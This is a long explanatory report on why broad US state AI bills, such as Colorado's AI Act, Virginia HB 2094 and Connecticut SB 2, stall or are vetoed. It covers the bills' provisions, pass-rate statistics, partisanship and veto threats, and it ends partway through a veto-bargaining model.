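# Why comprehensive state AI bills stall or get vetoed

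## What a comprehensive state AI bill is, and the steps it must pass

A comprehensive state AI bill is a proposed state law that sets general duties for artificial intelligence, either across many uses or for a whole class of AI models. Most state AI laws are much narrower, such as a ban on a certain kind of deepfake or a requirement that companies tell people they are talking to a chatbot. Since 2024, legislators in Connecticut, Colorado, California, Virginia and elsewhere have tried to pass the broader kind, mostly without success. Governors vetoed some of the bills, and legislatures let others die without a vote. Colorado enacted one but replaced it with a narrower law before the original took effect.

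States write these laws because Congress has passed no general AI law. In late 2024, more than 60 state legislators from both parties gave their reasons in an open letter, *Why now is the time to act on US state AI legislation*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. They expected Congress to keep doing nothing, noting that the last major federal law on data privacy dates from 1998 and protects only children. They also argued that people will not adopt a technology they distrust, and cited a Pew survey in which 52 percent of respondents felt more concerned than excited about AI.

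The bills fall into two groups. High-risk bills cover AI used in decisions that greatly affect people, such as who gets a job, a loan or an apartment. Frontier safety bills cover the companies that build the most powerful models and the risk that such a model contributes to a catastrophe. High-risk bills are much more common. In *The State of State AI*, Gluck, Do and Rice (2025) tracked 210 AI bills across 42 states for the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF), a Washington think tank funded mostly by the private sector. They classified about 12 percent of the bills as high-risk and about 3 percent as frontier safety.

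### The high-risk template and one rental application

High-risk bills closely resemble each other, even in their definitions. Rice, Francis and Lamont (2024), in *U.S. State AI Legislation*, reviewed the main bills of 2023 and 2024 and repeatedly found the same parts. The Colorado law, *Senate Bill 24-205* (Colorado General Assembly, 2024), has all of them, and a rental application shows how they would have worked together.

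Suppose a property company in Denver with 200 employees buys a tenant-scoring tool. The tool scores applicants on their income, credit history and eviction records, and a leasing agent looks at the score before accepting or rejecting them. The software firm that built the tool is the *developer*, and the property company is the *deployer*. Deciding whether to rent to an applicant is a *consequential decision* because housing is one of the eight areas the law lists, along with education, employment, lending, insurance, health care, legal services and essential government services. The definition also covers cost and terms, so requiring a bigger deposit because of a low score would probably count too.

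In Colorado, it hardly matters that the leasing agent makes the final decision. A tool is high-risk if it makes the decision or is a *substantial factor* in making it. A substantial factor is any AI output that assists in the decision and could change the outcome, so a score on the agent's screen easily qualifies.

The harm at issue is *algorithmic discrimination*, which means unlawful different treatment of a protected group, or an unlawful effect on one, that results from the use of an AI system. The word "unlawful" matters because an unequal result alone does not prove discrimination under existing civil rights law. If the tool turns down disabled applicants at twice the rate of others, that result, known as disparate impact, opens an inquiry into whether the practice is discriminatory. Rice and colleagues thought it unclear how the new AI provisions would interact with that inquiry.

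Both firms owe the applicant a *duty of reasonable care*, which means they must take the precautions a sensible firm would take against discrimination that they know of or could reasonably foresee. AB 2930, a stricter California bill from 2024, would have barred a tool once an impact assessment found a reasonable risk of discrimination. Industry preferred the duty of care, while consumer advocates worried that it departed from civil rights standards. Under Colorado's version, a firm that complies with the rest of the statute gets a rebuttable presumption that it used reasonable care, so the state would have to prove otherwise. In practice, most of a firm's burden is therefore meeting the statute's specific requirements.

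The software firm's duties would mainly involve documentation. It would have to give the property company a summary of the training data, a description of the tool's known limitations and discrimination risks, an account of how it tested the tool, and instructions for monitoring it. It would also have to post a public statement about its high-risk tools. If it learned that the tool had caused or probably caused discrimination, it would have 90 days to tell the attorney general and every customer it knew of. It would not have to disclose trade secrets.

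The property company has more to do because it deals with the applicant. It would need a risk management program that is reasonable in light of recognized standards, such as the AI risk framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency. It would also need an *impact assessment*, a written review of the tool's purpose, risks and safeguards, repeated every year and within 90 days of any substantial change to the tool. Before the decision, the company would have to tell applicants that an AI tool plays a part in it. It would have to give rejected applicants the main reasons, how much the score contributed, and the type and source of the data behind it. They could correct errors, such as an eviction that belongs to someone with the same name, and appeal, to a human where technically feasible.

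A landlord with fewer than 50 full-time employees could skip the risk program, the assessment and the public statement if it used the tool as intended, did not train the tool on its own data and gave applicants the developer's assessment. It would still have to use reasonable care, give notice and offer an appeal.

Only the attorney general could enforce the act. A rejected applicant could not sue under it but kept any existing rights to sue. A firm would have a defense if it found and fixed its own violation and otherwise followed a recognized risk framework. Virginia's HB 2094, a similar bill, set civil penalties of up to $1,000 per violation and up to $10,000 per willful violation, according to the text in AGORA's *Virginia HB2094 (High-Risk Artificial Intelligence Developer And Deployer Act)* (2025).

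The bills differ most on how much human involvement exempts a tool from the law. Industry representatives feared that a loose test would cover spreadsheets and scheduling software, while civil rights groups feared that a strict one would let firms avoid the law by having someone rubber-stamp the output. Rice and colleagues found that neither side was happy with the compromise test, "substantial factor". New York City's Local Law 144 offers some evidence for the civil rights groups' concern. It covers hiring tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion, and when Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for compliance, they found 18 posted audits and 13 notices. Some of the other employers may not use such tools, so these figures are suggestive at best.

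Virginia's legislators chose a stricter test. According to WilmerHale's *Comprehensive AI Bill Poised for Governor’s Signature in Virginia* (2025), the AI output had to be the "principal basis" of the decision, which AGORA's text defines as use without human review or without meaningful consideration by a human. If the Denver landlord were in Richmond, it would probably fall outside the bill as long as the agent meaningfully considered the score. Connecticut's SB 2 of 2025 also had an exclusion for meaningful human involvement, according to Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sSB 2* (2025). The bill named rentals among the covered decisions and added a third role, the integrator, for a firm that builds somebody else's AI system into its own product. A firm would have had to report discrimination to the attorney general only if it reached at least 1,000 consumers.

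### How the template spread

The similarity between these bills can be traced to a working group of state legislators. In May 2023, James Maroney, a Democratic state senator in Connecticut, told a reporter that he planned to bring legislators from other states together on AI. According to Pluribus News' *Multistate AI working group swells to more than 200 lawmakers*, more than 60 legislators began meeting that September, and within about a year the group had more than 200 members from at least 45 states. The legislators' open letter, however, dates the start of their cooperation to 2022. The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) organized the meetings, some of which were open only to lawmakers and staff. The steering committee listed in Future of Privacy Forum (2024) had members from both parties, including Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored Colorado's law, and Michelle Maldonado, who sponsored Virginia's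 bill.

Maroney wanted states to use shared definitions because technology companies had told states "loud and clear" that they disliked a *patchwork*, meaning many differing state laws that one company must follow at once. Opponents still made the same complaint about the resulting bills.

The borrowing shows in the wording. Maroney's bill, Connecticut General Assembly's *Committee Bill No. 2* (2024), required developers to use reasonable care against "any known or reasonably foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination", and Colorado's law uses the same nine words. Rice and colleagues find that the phrase "substantial factor" was borrowed in the same way. Membership in the group is weaker evidence of borrowing. Giovanni Capriglione, a Texas Republican, also sat on the steering committee, but he worked on his own AI bill with the Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative group, and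 Future of Privacy Forum denied any part in the bill.

That denial came in February 2025, when critics of state AI laws had begun to attack the working group. Jules Polonetsky, FPF's chief executive, wrote that the think tank did not work to import European-style regulation, and withdrew it from the group to protect its nonpartisan reputation. By April, Maroney was describing the group as "on pause," according to Privacy Daily's *Conn Senator Expects Floor Votes in May on AI Privacy Bills* (2025).

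### What frontier safety bills regulate instead

A frontier safety bill places no duties on the landlord, or on the firm that built the scoring tool unless that firm also trains some of the largest AI models in the world. The best-known bill of this kind is California's SB 1047 of 2024. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act followed in 2025 with lighter requirements. Gluck and colleagues write that the 2025 bills define which developers they cover by cost and computing power, with a threshold of 10^26 operations (a one followed by 26 zeros). Those developers must write safety protocols that set out their internal controls and the steps they take to reduce risk. The protocols address risks such as a large-scale security failure that injures people or damages critical infrastructure, rather than individual decisions such as the rejection of a rental application.

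### From introduction to law

Both kinds of bill go through the same stages and can fail at any of them. A sponsor introduces the bill in one chamber, and it goes to a committee, which can amend it, vote it down or never vote on it. A bill that costs the state money often has to pass a budget committee too. The full chamber then votes on the bill, if the leaders who control the calendar allow it. The second chamber repeats the process, and if it changes the text, the first chamber has to agree to the changes. The governor can then sign the bill or veto it. Legislators can still enact a vetoed bill by an *override*, which usually takes two thirds of each chamber. A bill can also fail because the legislative session ends before it gets through these steps.

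Colorado's law got through the legislature in four weeks. According to the official record, the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the bill entered the Senate on April 10, 2024. It cleared the Judiciary Committee two weeks later by 3 votes to 2, so a single senator could have ended it there. The Senate passed it 23–11 on May 3. A House committee approved it 7–4 the next day, and the House passed an amended version 41–22 on May 8. The Senate accepted the changes that day, and Governor Jared Polis signed the bill on May 17. Its duties were due to start in February 2026, but the start was later delayed to June, according to the law firm FKKS (2026).

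Virginia's HB 2094 passed nearly every stage by a thin margin. Plural Policy's vote log, *HB 2094* (2025), shows that two House committees each passed it 12–10, the full House 51–47 and the Senate 21–19. Governor Glenn Youngkin vetoed it on March 24, 2025, and the House sustained the veto on April 2. An override was never realistic, because the bill had won only 52–46, or 53 percent, in the last House vote before the veto, well short of the two thirds required.

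Connecticut's SB 2 passed the Senate on April 24, 2024, and Plural Policy's *SB 2* (2024) lists it on the House calendar the next day as item 426. The House never voted on the bill, so no House roll call shows who supported or opposed it. Governor Ned Lamont had made a *veto threat*, a signal before passage that he would not sign the bill as it stood.

### "Comprehensive" has no fixed meaning

Lawyers and advocates use "comprehensive" loosely. WilmerHale called Virginia's bill "comprehensive" in a headline while explaining that it covered fewer systems than Colorado's law. Consumer Federation of America (2025), which thought the Virginia bill was full of loopholes, called it "comprehensive-ish". A legal-press survey, *Top Data Privacy AI Developments of 2025* (2025), counts Texas's HB 149 as comprehensive alongside Colorado's law, even though IAPP describes the Texas law as a grab-bag that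 burdens companies less than many recent bills. Gluck and colleagues treat "comprehensive AI" as its own category, separate from high-risk and frontier bills, that makes up about 2 percent of bills.

SB 1047 fits the term "comprehensive" least well, since it covered only the few companies that train the largest models. It was comprehensive in the sense that it imposed general duties on a whole class of models, regardless of how they were used. By the middle of 2025, Colorado was the only state that had enacted a comprehensive AI law, or one of two if the definition includes Texas's law.

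| Bill | Year | Family | Fate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut SB 2 | 2024 | High-risk | Passed the Senate; no House vote |
| Colorado SB 24-205 (Colorado AI Act) | 2024 | High-risk | Signed; delayed, then replaced before it took effect |
| California SB 1047 | 2024 | Frontier safety | Passed both chambers; vetoed |
| Virginia HB 2094 | 2025 | High-risk | Passed both chambers; vetoed; veto sustained |
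| Connecticut SB 2 (second attempt) | 2025 | High-risk | Senate passed a cut-down version; no House vote |
| Texas HB 149 | 2025 | Mixed, mostly bans on specific uses | Signed; in force since January 1, 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 2025 | Frontier safety, narrower | Signed |
| New York RAISE Act | 2025 | Frontier safety, narrower | Signed |

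## How often state AI bills fail, and at which step

Most state AI bills fail, as do most state bills on any subject. MultiState, a firm that tracks legislation for clients, reports in *2025 State of State AI Policy* that legislators introduced 634 AI bills in 2024 and enacted 99, or about 16 percent. In 2025 they introduced 1,208 and enacted 144, or about 12 percent. MultiState's *2025 Enacted AI Laws* (2025) reports that, on average, fewer than 15 percent of state bills across all subjects become law.

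A similar share of bills became law when there were far fewer of them. *Investigating the politics and content of US State artificial intelligence legislation* (Parinandi, Crosson and colleagues, 2024) counted 181 bills from 2018 to 2022, of which 27, or 15 percent, became law.

The figures for 2026 are incomplete. *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), from Engine, an advocacy group for start-ups, reports more than 1,500 bills in 45 states. In *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, Brennen (2026) of New York University counted 109 new AI laws by July 1, down from 121 by the same date in 2025. That would mean about 7 percent of the 2026 bills had become law, but the two counts come from different trackers, and several legislatures were still in session. The number of states passing AI laws also fell, from 39 to 29, which Brennen thinks may be an effect of the threat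 of federal preemption.

### Why the counts differ

Counts of new AI laws in 2025 vary widely. Brennen, Mohammed and colleagues count 159 in *State Technology Policy Report 2025*, and MultiState counts 144. Jamison and Palacios Figueroa (2026) count roughly 100 in *More Than 1,000 AI Bills Later, Here’s What States Are Actually Doing*, and Gluck and colleagues count 20.

Most of the gap comes from the definition of an AI bill. MultiState counts bills on task forces, facial recognition and self-driving cars. Of its 144 laws, 67 deal with deepfakes, 27 impose no mandates and 22 bind only public agencies. Only 28 contain specific mandates for private companies that develop or deploy AI. Gluck and colleagues exclude criminal statutes, elections, housing and other areas less likely to create duties for AI companies, which leaves 210 bills. The enactment rate for these bills is slightly lower,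 at 9.5 percent, and even that is too high, because nine of the 20 bills counted as enacted had passed both chambers but still awaited a governor's decision.

Counting rules also affect the enactment rate. In New York, one law often starts as two companion bills, and MultiState counts both as introduced but only one as enacted, which lowers the rate. Most states have two-year sessions, as MultiState's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Legislation* explains, so a bill that has not passed by December of the first year may still pass in the second.

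### Two gates, and an example with 100 bills

*The Bottleneck in AI Governance* (Khan, Akengin and colleagues, ICML 2026) examined 1,419 bills from all 50 states between 2017 and 2026. Most never got a floor vote, meaning a vote of the full chamber. To find out what stops bills, the researchers used a two-stage hurdle model. The first stage uses all the bills to estimate the chance that a bill gets a floor vote. The second uses only the bills that got a floor vote to estimate the chance that such a bill becomes law. Multiplying the two gives a bill's overall chance of becoming law.

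An example shows why the separation helps. Suppose legislators introduce 100 bills. Half go to a committee that readily sends bills to the floor, and half go to one that rarely does. In each committee, half the bills have bipartisan support.

| Committee and support | Bills | Get a floor vote | Become law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Willing committee, both parties | 25 | 15 | 9 |
| Willing committee, one party | 25 | 15 | 3 |
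| Reluctant committee, both parties | 25 | 5 | 3 |
| Reluctant committee, one party | 25 | 5 | 1 |
| All bills | 100 | 40 | 16 |

The committee affects only whether a bill reaches the floor, and party support affects only whether it becomes law after that. Of the bills that reach the floor, 40 percent from either committee become law, but 12 of 20 two-party bills do, compared with 4 of 20 one-party bills. The last column doesn't show this difference because the two factors have equal overall effects. The willing committee's bills become law 24 percent of the time and the reluctant committee's 8 percent, and the figures for two-party and one-party bills are the same.

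In the real data, Khan and colleagues identified referral to a specialist committee as the main barrier to a floor vote, and agreement between the parties as the decisive factor in enactment. In slides about Congress, three of the same researchers, Khan, Rushdi and Akengin, similarly reported that AI bills go to subcommittees and stall. According to *From Proposals to Enactment*, 4.23 percent of federal AI bills reached any final outcome. States enact AI laws at eight times the federal rate.

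A bill can stall in committee without losing a vote. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026) describes one example, North Carolina's House Bill 934, which has enforcement provisions. The Regulatory Reform committee reported it favorably on April 29, 2025, and a judiciary committee approved a revised version a week later. The bill then went to the Election Law committee and stayed there.

The committee result is hard to interpret as cause and effect, because legislative leaders usually choose the committee and may send bills they already want to stop to committees that won't act on them. *Regulating AI* (2026) cites a finding that states with AI study committees were more likely to pass consumer protection laws. That link may not be causal either, since legislators who already want such a law have good reason to set up a study committee.

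The second stage, from a floor vote to enactment, covers several steps, including the vote in the other chamber and the governor's signature. Most bills fail before they get a floor vote. Connecticut SB 2, California SB 1047, Virginia HB 2094 and the Colorado AI Act all got one, so what happened to them afterwards is a less typical kind of failure.

### Wealth, education and the economy

In *Analyzing the passage of state-level AI bills*, a Brookings Institution study, Denford, Dawson and colleagues (2026) examined which states pass AI laws. They sorted 386 bills into passed, failed and still active as of October 20, 2025, and scored each state on income, poverty reduction, workforce skills, business conditions, the governor's party and the way the state usually votes. They then used qualitative comparative analysis, which looks for combinations of conditions that go with an outcome. Unlike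 a regression, it does not estimate how much each condition changes the odds.

Richer and more educated states had more failed AI bills and higher failure rates. States with stronger business conditions, and those that had done more to reduce poverty, had fewer failures. Denford and colleagues suggest that educated states write more ambitious and technical bills, which attract more opponents.

These results are based on few failed bills. Of the 114 bills on responsible governance, 44 had passed and 64 were still active, which leaves six that had failed. Of the bills on transparency and trust, 80 percent were active and 15.5 percent had passed, so fewer than 5 percent had failed. Some of the difference between states may reflect their legislative calendars, since a bill that carries over to a second year in one state stays "active" while the same bill would expire in another.

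The role of business is also unclear. Denford and colleagues speculate that powerful technology industries stall bills in rich Democratic states, but they also credit strong business communities with helping legislators improve bills and reduce opposition. Both could be true, in which case the presence of industry alone does not predict much.

Parinandi and colleagues instead used regression to estimate each state's chance of enacting an AI law in a given year. The chance was lower when unemployment or inflation was high, which they attribute to legislators' fear of looking inattentive to jobs if they take up AI in a weak economy. States with larger economies and states where Democrats controlled the whole government were somewhat more likely to enact AI laws, but the evidence for both was weaker. The governor's party made no significant difference.

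The inflation result deserves the least weight. The study uses the national inflation rate, which is the same for every state in a given year, so the estimate rests on only a few yearly values. Other events in those years, including the pandemic, could have produced the same pattern. When Parinandi and colleagues looked at individual votes, the relationship reversed in some of their models, with legislators more likely to vote for AI bills in bad economic times. They suggest that legislators might see a bill's value but put off enacting it.

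### How AI votes became partisan

Parinandi and colleagues also collected 32 final-passage votes from 2019 to 2022 and divided the bills into consumer protection and everything else, mostly economic development. Republicans were about 16 percentage points less likely than Democrats to vote for consumer protection bills, but the parties did not differ consistently on the other bills. Early AI votes were less partisan than the average vote in state legislatures, but by 2022 they were more partisan than average.

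The gap is between 99.8 percent and 84 percent support, so most Republicans still voted yes. The true disagreement is probably wider, because bills that reach a final vote usually pass, and the data leave out bills that leaders hold back because they would divide the chamber.

*How New Issues Become Polarized*, by Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, examines what starts the partisan division over AI. They emailed all 7,355 state legislators at the end of 2021, and 129 offices answered. The parties hardly differed on general questions. Overall, 65 percent of respondents wanted to start regulating AI now, and 73 percent called its social and ethical risks a major concern. The parties split over how to regulate it, with 67 percent of Democrats but only 38 percent of Republicans choosing formal government regulation. Only about 2 percent of those contacted responded, so legislators already interested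 in AI may be overrepresented.

The researchers then traced the debates over four laws enacted between 2019 and 2022. In Idaho, a bill on software that assesses defendants before trial originally required proof that the software was free of bias. After opponents disputed that there was any racial bias to fix, the Republican sponsor dropped the requirement but kept public access to the software's data and documents. The bill passed unanimously. Illinois legislators from both parties agreed in 2019 that employers must notify applicants and get their consent before using AI to analyze video interviews. Two years later, a small group of Republicans voted against an amendment that required some of those employers to report applicants' race.

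In 2021, Colorado passed a bill on discrimination in insurance pricing on a party-line vote. Insurers and business groups opposed it, while civil rights and consumer groups supported it. The next year, the state passed a bill on government use of facial recognition with more Republican support, though its controls were stricter than the insurance law's. Six academics testified for the facial recognition bill, and the discussion covered several problems, including racial discrimination.

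Jacobson and colleagues conclude that a bill divides the parties when it addresses a problem they already fight over, uses stronger regulatory tools, draws in partisan allies, or falls in a policy area that is already polarized. High-risk bills meet at least two of these conditions because they treat discrimination as the central harm and attach legal duties to it. The study covers only bills that became law, so it cannot show that partisan division caused any bill to fail.

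Later data suggest that cross-party support helps but is not necessary. By Brennen's count, only 32 percent of the AI laws enacted in 2025 had sponsors from both parties. One party controls many states and can pass bills there without the other's support. In the supplementary data from Gluck and colleagues, Republicans sponsored 25 percent of the bills introduced in 2025 and 40 percent of those enacted. This is probably partly because a larger share of their bills concerned government oversight and strategy (43 percent, against 27 percent of Democratic bills), and such bills pass more easily. In the Brookings data, responsible governance had the highest pass rate of any theme, at 39 percent.

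### Do broad bills fail more often than narrow ones?

Brennen and colleagues report that all of the dozens of "comprehensive" bills on algorithmic discrimination failed in 2025, and they describe a general shift to narrower laws. Most narrow bills failed too, so these failures are strong evidence against breadth only if the broad bills did worse than chance would predict.

Gluck and colleagues' high-risk category contains roughly 25 bills. Two became law, or 8 percent, which is close to the 9.5 percent average for all their bills. Neither law was comprehensive. Connecticut's SB 1295, sponsored by James Maroney, added rules on automated decisions to the state's privacy law, and Utah's SB 226 limited an existing disclosure rule to high-risk interactions. The other 23 or so bills failed. If each had independently had a 9.5 percent chance of passing, all 23 would have failed about one time in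 ten. MultiState counted only about a dozen broad bills on deployers, and at its 12 percent passage rate, all of them would fail about one time in five.

A single year is therefore weak evidence, especially because the bills shared a template and faced the same opponents. The longer record is stronger evidence. By mid-2026, Colorado was still the only state that had enacted a broad algorithmic discrimination law, and it had cut that law back. Brennen calls the result a "near total collapse" of such protection.

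High-risk bills do not seem to fail especially early. Five of the roughly 25 passed at least one chamber in 2025 without becoming law: two in California and one each in Connecticut, New York and Virginia. Counting the two that became law, more than a quarter passed at least one chamber, compared with about a fifth of all the bills Gluck and colleagues tracked. The numbers are small, but high-risk bills seem to have most of their trouble after the first floor vote.

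Frontier safety bills don't fit the pattern well. They cover a whole class of models, yet two of the six or so that Gluck and colleagues counted in 2025 became law, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. Illinois legislators followed in 2026 with a bill that requires outside audits. *CCIA Report Illustrates Expanding State Artificial Intelligence Regulation This Year* (Jones, 2026) lists that bill among the year's main developments. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the most demanding frontier proposals failed, while modest ones close to what companies already did became law. For these bills, strict requirements seem to have been a bigger obstacle than broad coverage.

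Broad and narrow bills are also hard to separate, because legislators narrow bills to pass them. Texas's HB 149 began as a comprehensive bill, and MultiState's *Despite Narrow Focus, AI Bills Stall in State Legislatures* calls the text that reached the governor "pared-back". If bills are classified by their final text, a broad bill that passed after being narrowed counts as a narrow law, while those that were never narrowed stay in the broad group. This exaggerates how much breadth hurts a bill's chances.

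Narrow bills often fail too. Companion chatbots were the most active subject of 2026 and had support in both parties. Brennen found that legislators introduced more than 100 bills on them and had enacted 14 by July 1, a rate below 14 percent. Governors also veto narrow bills. Steptoe's *2026 State Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) lists a veto of California's AB 1064, which covered children's use of chatbots.

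The clearest case came from New York in November 2026. Assemblymember Clyde Vanel and Senator Kristen Gonzalez had introduced a bill that mainly required generative AI systems to clearly display a notice that their output may be inaccurate, as ChatGPT already does. They wrote it after Meta's AI invented sexual harassment allegations against several state lawmakers, including both of them. The legislature passed the bill almost unanimously, but Governor Kathy Hochul vetoed it on November 20 after technology and film groups lobbied against it (Campbell, 2026, *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings*).

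The bill imposed only a small duty, but Governor Hochul objected to how broadly it applied. She said it took an "inflexible one-size-fits-all approach", and she thought it might violate free-speech protections. It would have covered artistic and expressive content that nobody expects to be factual. The bill failed despite cross-party agreement. Vanel, who thought the wording was already flexible enough for different platforms, hoped to work out a compromise with the governor in 2027.

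### What state-level patterns leave open about a single veto

Vetoes of comprehensive bills are too rare for this kind of statistical analysis. Of the five bills on high-risk AI that passed a chamber in 2025 without becoming law, only Virginia's reached a governor. The two best-known vetoes came from a Democrat, Gavin Newsom of California, and a Republican, Glenn Youngkin of Virginia.

A correlation across states also describes the states as a group, so it doesn't show why any one bill failed. If AI bills fail more often in rich states, that doesn't mean California's wealth, or the companies that produce it, led Newsom to veto SB 1047. He could have had reasons these studies don't measure, such as a flaw in the bill's text.

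Studies that rely on recorded legislative actions can misidentify the step at which a bill failed. In such data, Connecticut's SB 2 of 2024 looks the same as a bill that had too few supporters in the House, so a study will miss Governor Lamont's veto threat and attribute the failure to the legislature. Telling the two explanations apart requires knowing when Lamont objected and what House leaders did next.

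## How a veto threat stops a bill before a vote: Connecticut SB 2

The Connecticut Senate passed SB 2 in April 2024, and in May 2025 it passed a much weaker bill with the same number. Governor Ned Lamont objected both times, and House Speaker Matt Ritter let each session end without calling a vote. Lamont, Ritter and the bill's sponsor, James Maroney, are all Democrats, and their party controlled both chambers. A veto would have made a disagreement within the party public, which gave House leaders a reason to avoid one.

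### 2024: Lamont says he would veto

A 2023 law set up a working group of legislators, scientists, academics and industry representatives to recommend AI policy. The group agreed on subjects such as deepfakes and job training but not on rules for private companies, according to *Sweeping Artificial Intelligence Bill Stalls in House* (2024) by CBIA, a Connecticut business association that opposed much of the bill. Maroney included those rules anyway, as the first seven sections of SB 2.

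Committees approved the bill easily. LegiScan's *An Act Concerning Artificial Intelligence* (2024) records votes of 22–0 in the General Law Committee on March 12 and 29–6 in the Judiciary Committee on April 22. Connecticut's committees have members from both chambers, so these are the only recorded votes House members cast on the bill. LegiScan also lists 71 Democratic sponsors, at least 47 of them House members, since only 24 Democrats sat in the Senate. A bill needs 76 votes to pass a full House, but many supporters never sign on as sponsors.

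Connecticut Public's *Senate Democrats pass AI bill over Lamont's objections* (2024) reports that Ritter warned Maroney he probably wouldn't call the bill for a vote unless it addressed the administration's concerns about the first seven sections. Maroney narrowed the bill, but not enough to satisfy Lamont. The Senate passed it anyway on April 24, by 24 votes to 12, with every Republican opposed.

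That version imposed the same main duties as the Colorado law, but it also named criminal justice decisions, such as sentencing and parole. Employers with fewer than 50 workers were exempt if they did not train the tool on their own data. CBIA's *Senate Approves Sweeping AI Legislation* (2024) objected that the bill left "training" undefined, so a small employer that tuned hiring software to its own records might lose the exemption. Consumer Reports' *Connecticut’s landmark Artificial Intelligence bill clears the Senate* instead urged legislators to restore a requirement that companies tell people, before a decision, what personal information the tool would consider and why it was relevant.

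Lamont had so far only hinted at a veto. Connecticut Public noted that he disliked making explicit threats, and that Ritter could spare him from making one by not calling the bill for a vote. After the Senate vote, Ritter said he might call it unless the administration explicitly threatened a veto: "They're gonna have to say, 'We would veto the bill.'"

On May 7, the Connecticut Post reported that Lamont would veto SB 2 if it reached him. Maroney said the same day that the bill would not advance, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Bill Targeting Private Sector Stalls in Connecticut House* (2024), which attributed the stall to a standoff between Ritter and Lamont. The session ended at midnight on May 8. That night, Ritter said of the year's unfinished major bills that "there are just some bills you can't do because of time" (Newsday, 2024). Time was short, but SB 2 had been on the House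 calendar since April 25, and the decision not to call it came right after Lamont's veto threat.

### Lamont's reasons

SB 2 never reached Lamont, so he wrote no veto message, and his reasons come mostly from remarks to reporters. His main objection was to Connecticut acting alone. *Connecticut swings big on AI regulation—and strikes out* (Lazzaro, 2024) reports that he was not convinced that the country wants "50 states each doing their own thing", or that Connecticut should go first. He wanted governors to act as a group if the federal government would not.

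He also feared that start-ups would choose Georgia or Texas if Connecticut's rules were too burdensome. That claim needs to be tested separately against the economic evidence. The pace bothered him too, since legislators had rewritten the bill intensively in the two weeks before he spoke. He did support a smaller bill against election deepfakes and AI-generated pornography.

By 2025, Lamont was putting more weight on existing law. He told reporters that "our consumer protection laws are really strong" (Craven, 2025, *CT Senate approves sweeping AI regulations; Gov. Lamont might veto them*). His own bill that year would have stated explicitly that anti-discrimination law applies to AI. It would also have created an investment fund and a regulatory sandbox, which lets companies test products under supervision with some rules relaxed.

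A sponsor can answer some of these objections by weakening a bill, but not the objection to going first, because even a mild law can be the first of its kind. Colorado had enacted its law by 2025, so Connecticut could no longer be first in the country, and Lamont now worried about being "the first in the region". In 2024, Connecticut employers had suggested delaying the rules until enough neighboring states adopted similar ones. That would have met the objection without weakening any duty, but CBIA noted that SB 2 contained no such provision.

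### 2025: Maroney removes the main duties

Maroney's second bill already made some concessions. It no longer named sentencing and parole, and it gave firms a one-year grace period to fix violations. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research lists committee votes of 17–4, 28–11 and 37–11. The bill now faced opposition even in the General Law Committee, which had been unanimous the year before.

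The largest cuts came on May 14, the day of the Senate vote. That morning, Maroney announced that he had replaced the main mandates with an incentive. Companies that followed a recognized AI governance framework would be protected from punitive damages, according to Pluribus News' *Conn. Senate passes revised AI bill*. Opponents still objected, and he removed the discrimination sections entirely. Government Technology's *Connecticut State Senate Passes State AI Regulations Bill* reports that the deal with Senate Republicans came at about 9:30 p.m. and that debate began an hour later. The bill passed 32 to 4 shortly before midnight, with support from all 25 Democrats and seven of the 11 Republicans.

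| Provision | Senate version, April 2024 | Committee version, spring 2025 | Senate version, May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty of reasonable care | Developers and deployers | Developers, integrators and deployers | None |
| Impact assessments | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reasons for a rejection and a chance to appeal | Yes | Yes | Yes, but appeals only over incorrect data |
| Labels on AI-generated content | Yes | Yes | No |
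| Health care and insurance decisions | Covered | Covered | Left out |

The May version would still have required a Hartford landlord using a tenant-scoring tool to notify applicants, explain rejections and allow appeals over wrong data, but not to check whether the tool unlawfully screened out disabled applicants. MultiState's *Connecticut’s AI Bill Sheds Major Mandates* (2025) calls this version a transparency bill limited to deployers, with several programs to speed up AI adoption.

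The legislature's analysis of the weaker May version no longer lists the exclusion for meaningful human involvement, so more landlords and employers might have had to give notice, though they would have had much less to do.

Senator Gary Winfield, a member of the Black and Puerto Rican Caucus, voted yes but said the bill now had "a glaring hole in it," according to CT Mirror (2025). Maroney told Pluribus News that he was disappointed not to have built a bigger coalition. He had thought a strong bipartisan vote would give the bill its best chance in the House.

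Lamont's first response was fairly warm. Before the final changes he had called himself "really cautious about the bill", but the next day he called Maroney's work constructive and said he would look at it. Ritter said the House would love to run the bill if Maroney had reached a deal with the administration. He also said he tended to agree with Lamont, because Connecticut was too small to lead on the issue.

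The House did not act by the June 4 deadline. CBIA's *AI Regulatory Measure Fails* (2025) attributes the failure to strong opposition from business and the Lamont administration. CT Mirror reported that Ritter declined to call the bill after Lamont threatened to veto it. The threat seems to have been less public than in 2024, when Lamont told a newspaper outright that he would veto that year's bill.

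### The parts that passed by other routes

Some of SB 2's less disputed parts became law separately in 2025. CT Mirror reported that most of them were in the state budget bill, which provided $500,000 for an online AI academy and $100,000 for AI training at Boys and Girls Clubs. The same bill made sharing synthetic intimate images of a person without consent a crime starting October 1.

Lamont also signed SB 1295, Maroney's amendment to the state privacy law. It gave people the right to opt out of the use of their personal data in important automated decisions and to question the results. In housing cases, they could correct wrong information and have the decision reconsidered. Companies that collect sensitive data also had to tell people if they used it to train large language models.

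These rights overlap considerably with what was left of SB 2, so Lamont did not oppose every rule on automated decisions. He may have treated the two bills differently because SB 1295 extended a privacy law that Connecticut businesses already followed, while SB 2 would have created a separate AI law. SB 1484, a bill on algorithmic discrimination against employees, cleared committee but went no further.

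### Why a House majority would drop a bill it might pass

Political scientists call this kind of dispute *veto bargaining*. The standard work is Charles Cameron's *Veto Bargaining* (2000), which is about American presidents and Congress. Cameron argues that the power to veto has much of its effect before any veto, because legislators change or abandon a bill when they expect a veto.

In a simple version of the model, every possible AI law falls on a scale of strictness from 0 (no law) to 10. The legislature wants 10 and the governor wants 3, and each prefers outcomes closer to its own choice. The governor can only sign or veto a bill, and a veto leaves the state at 0.

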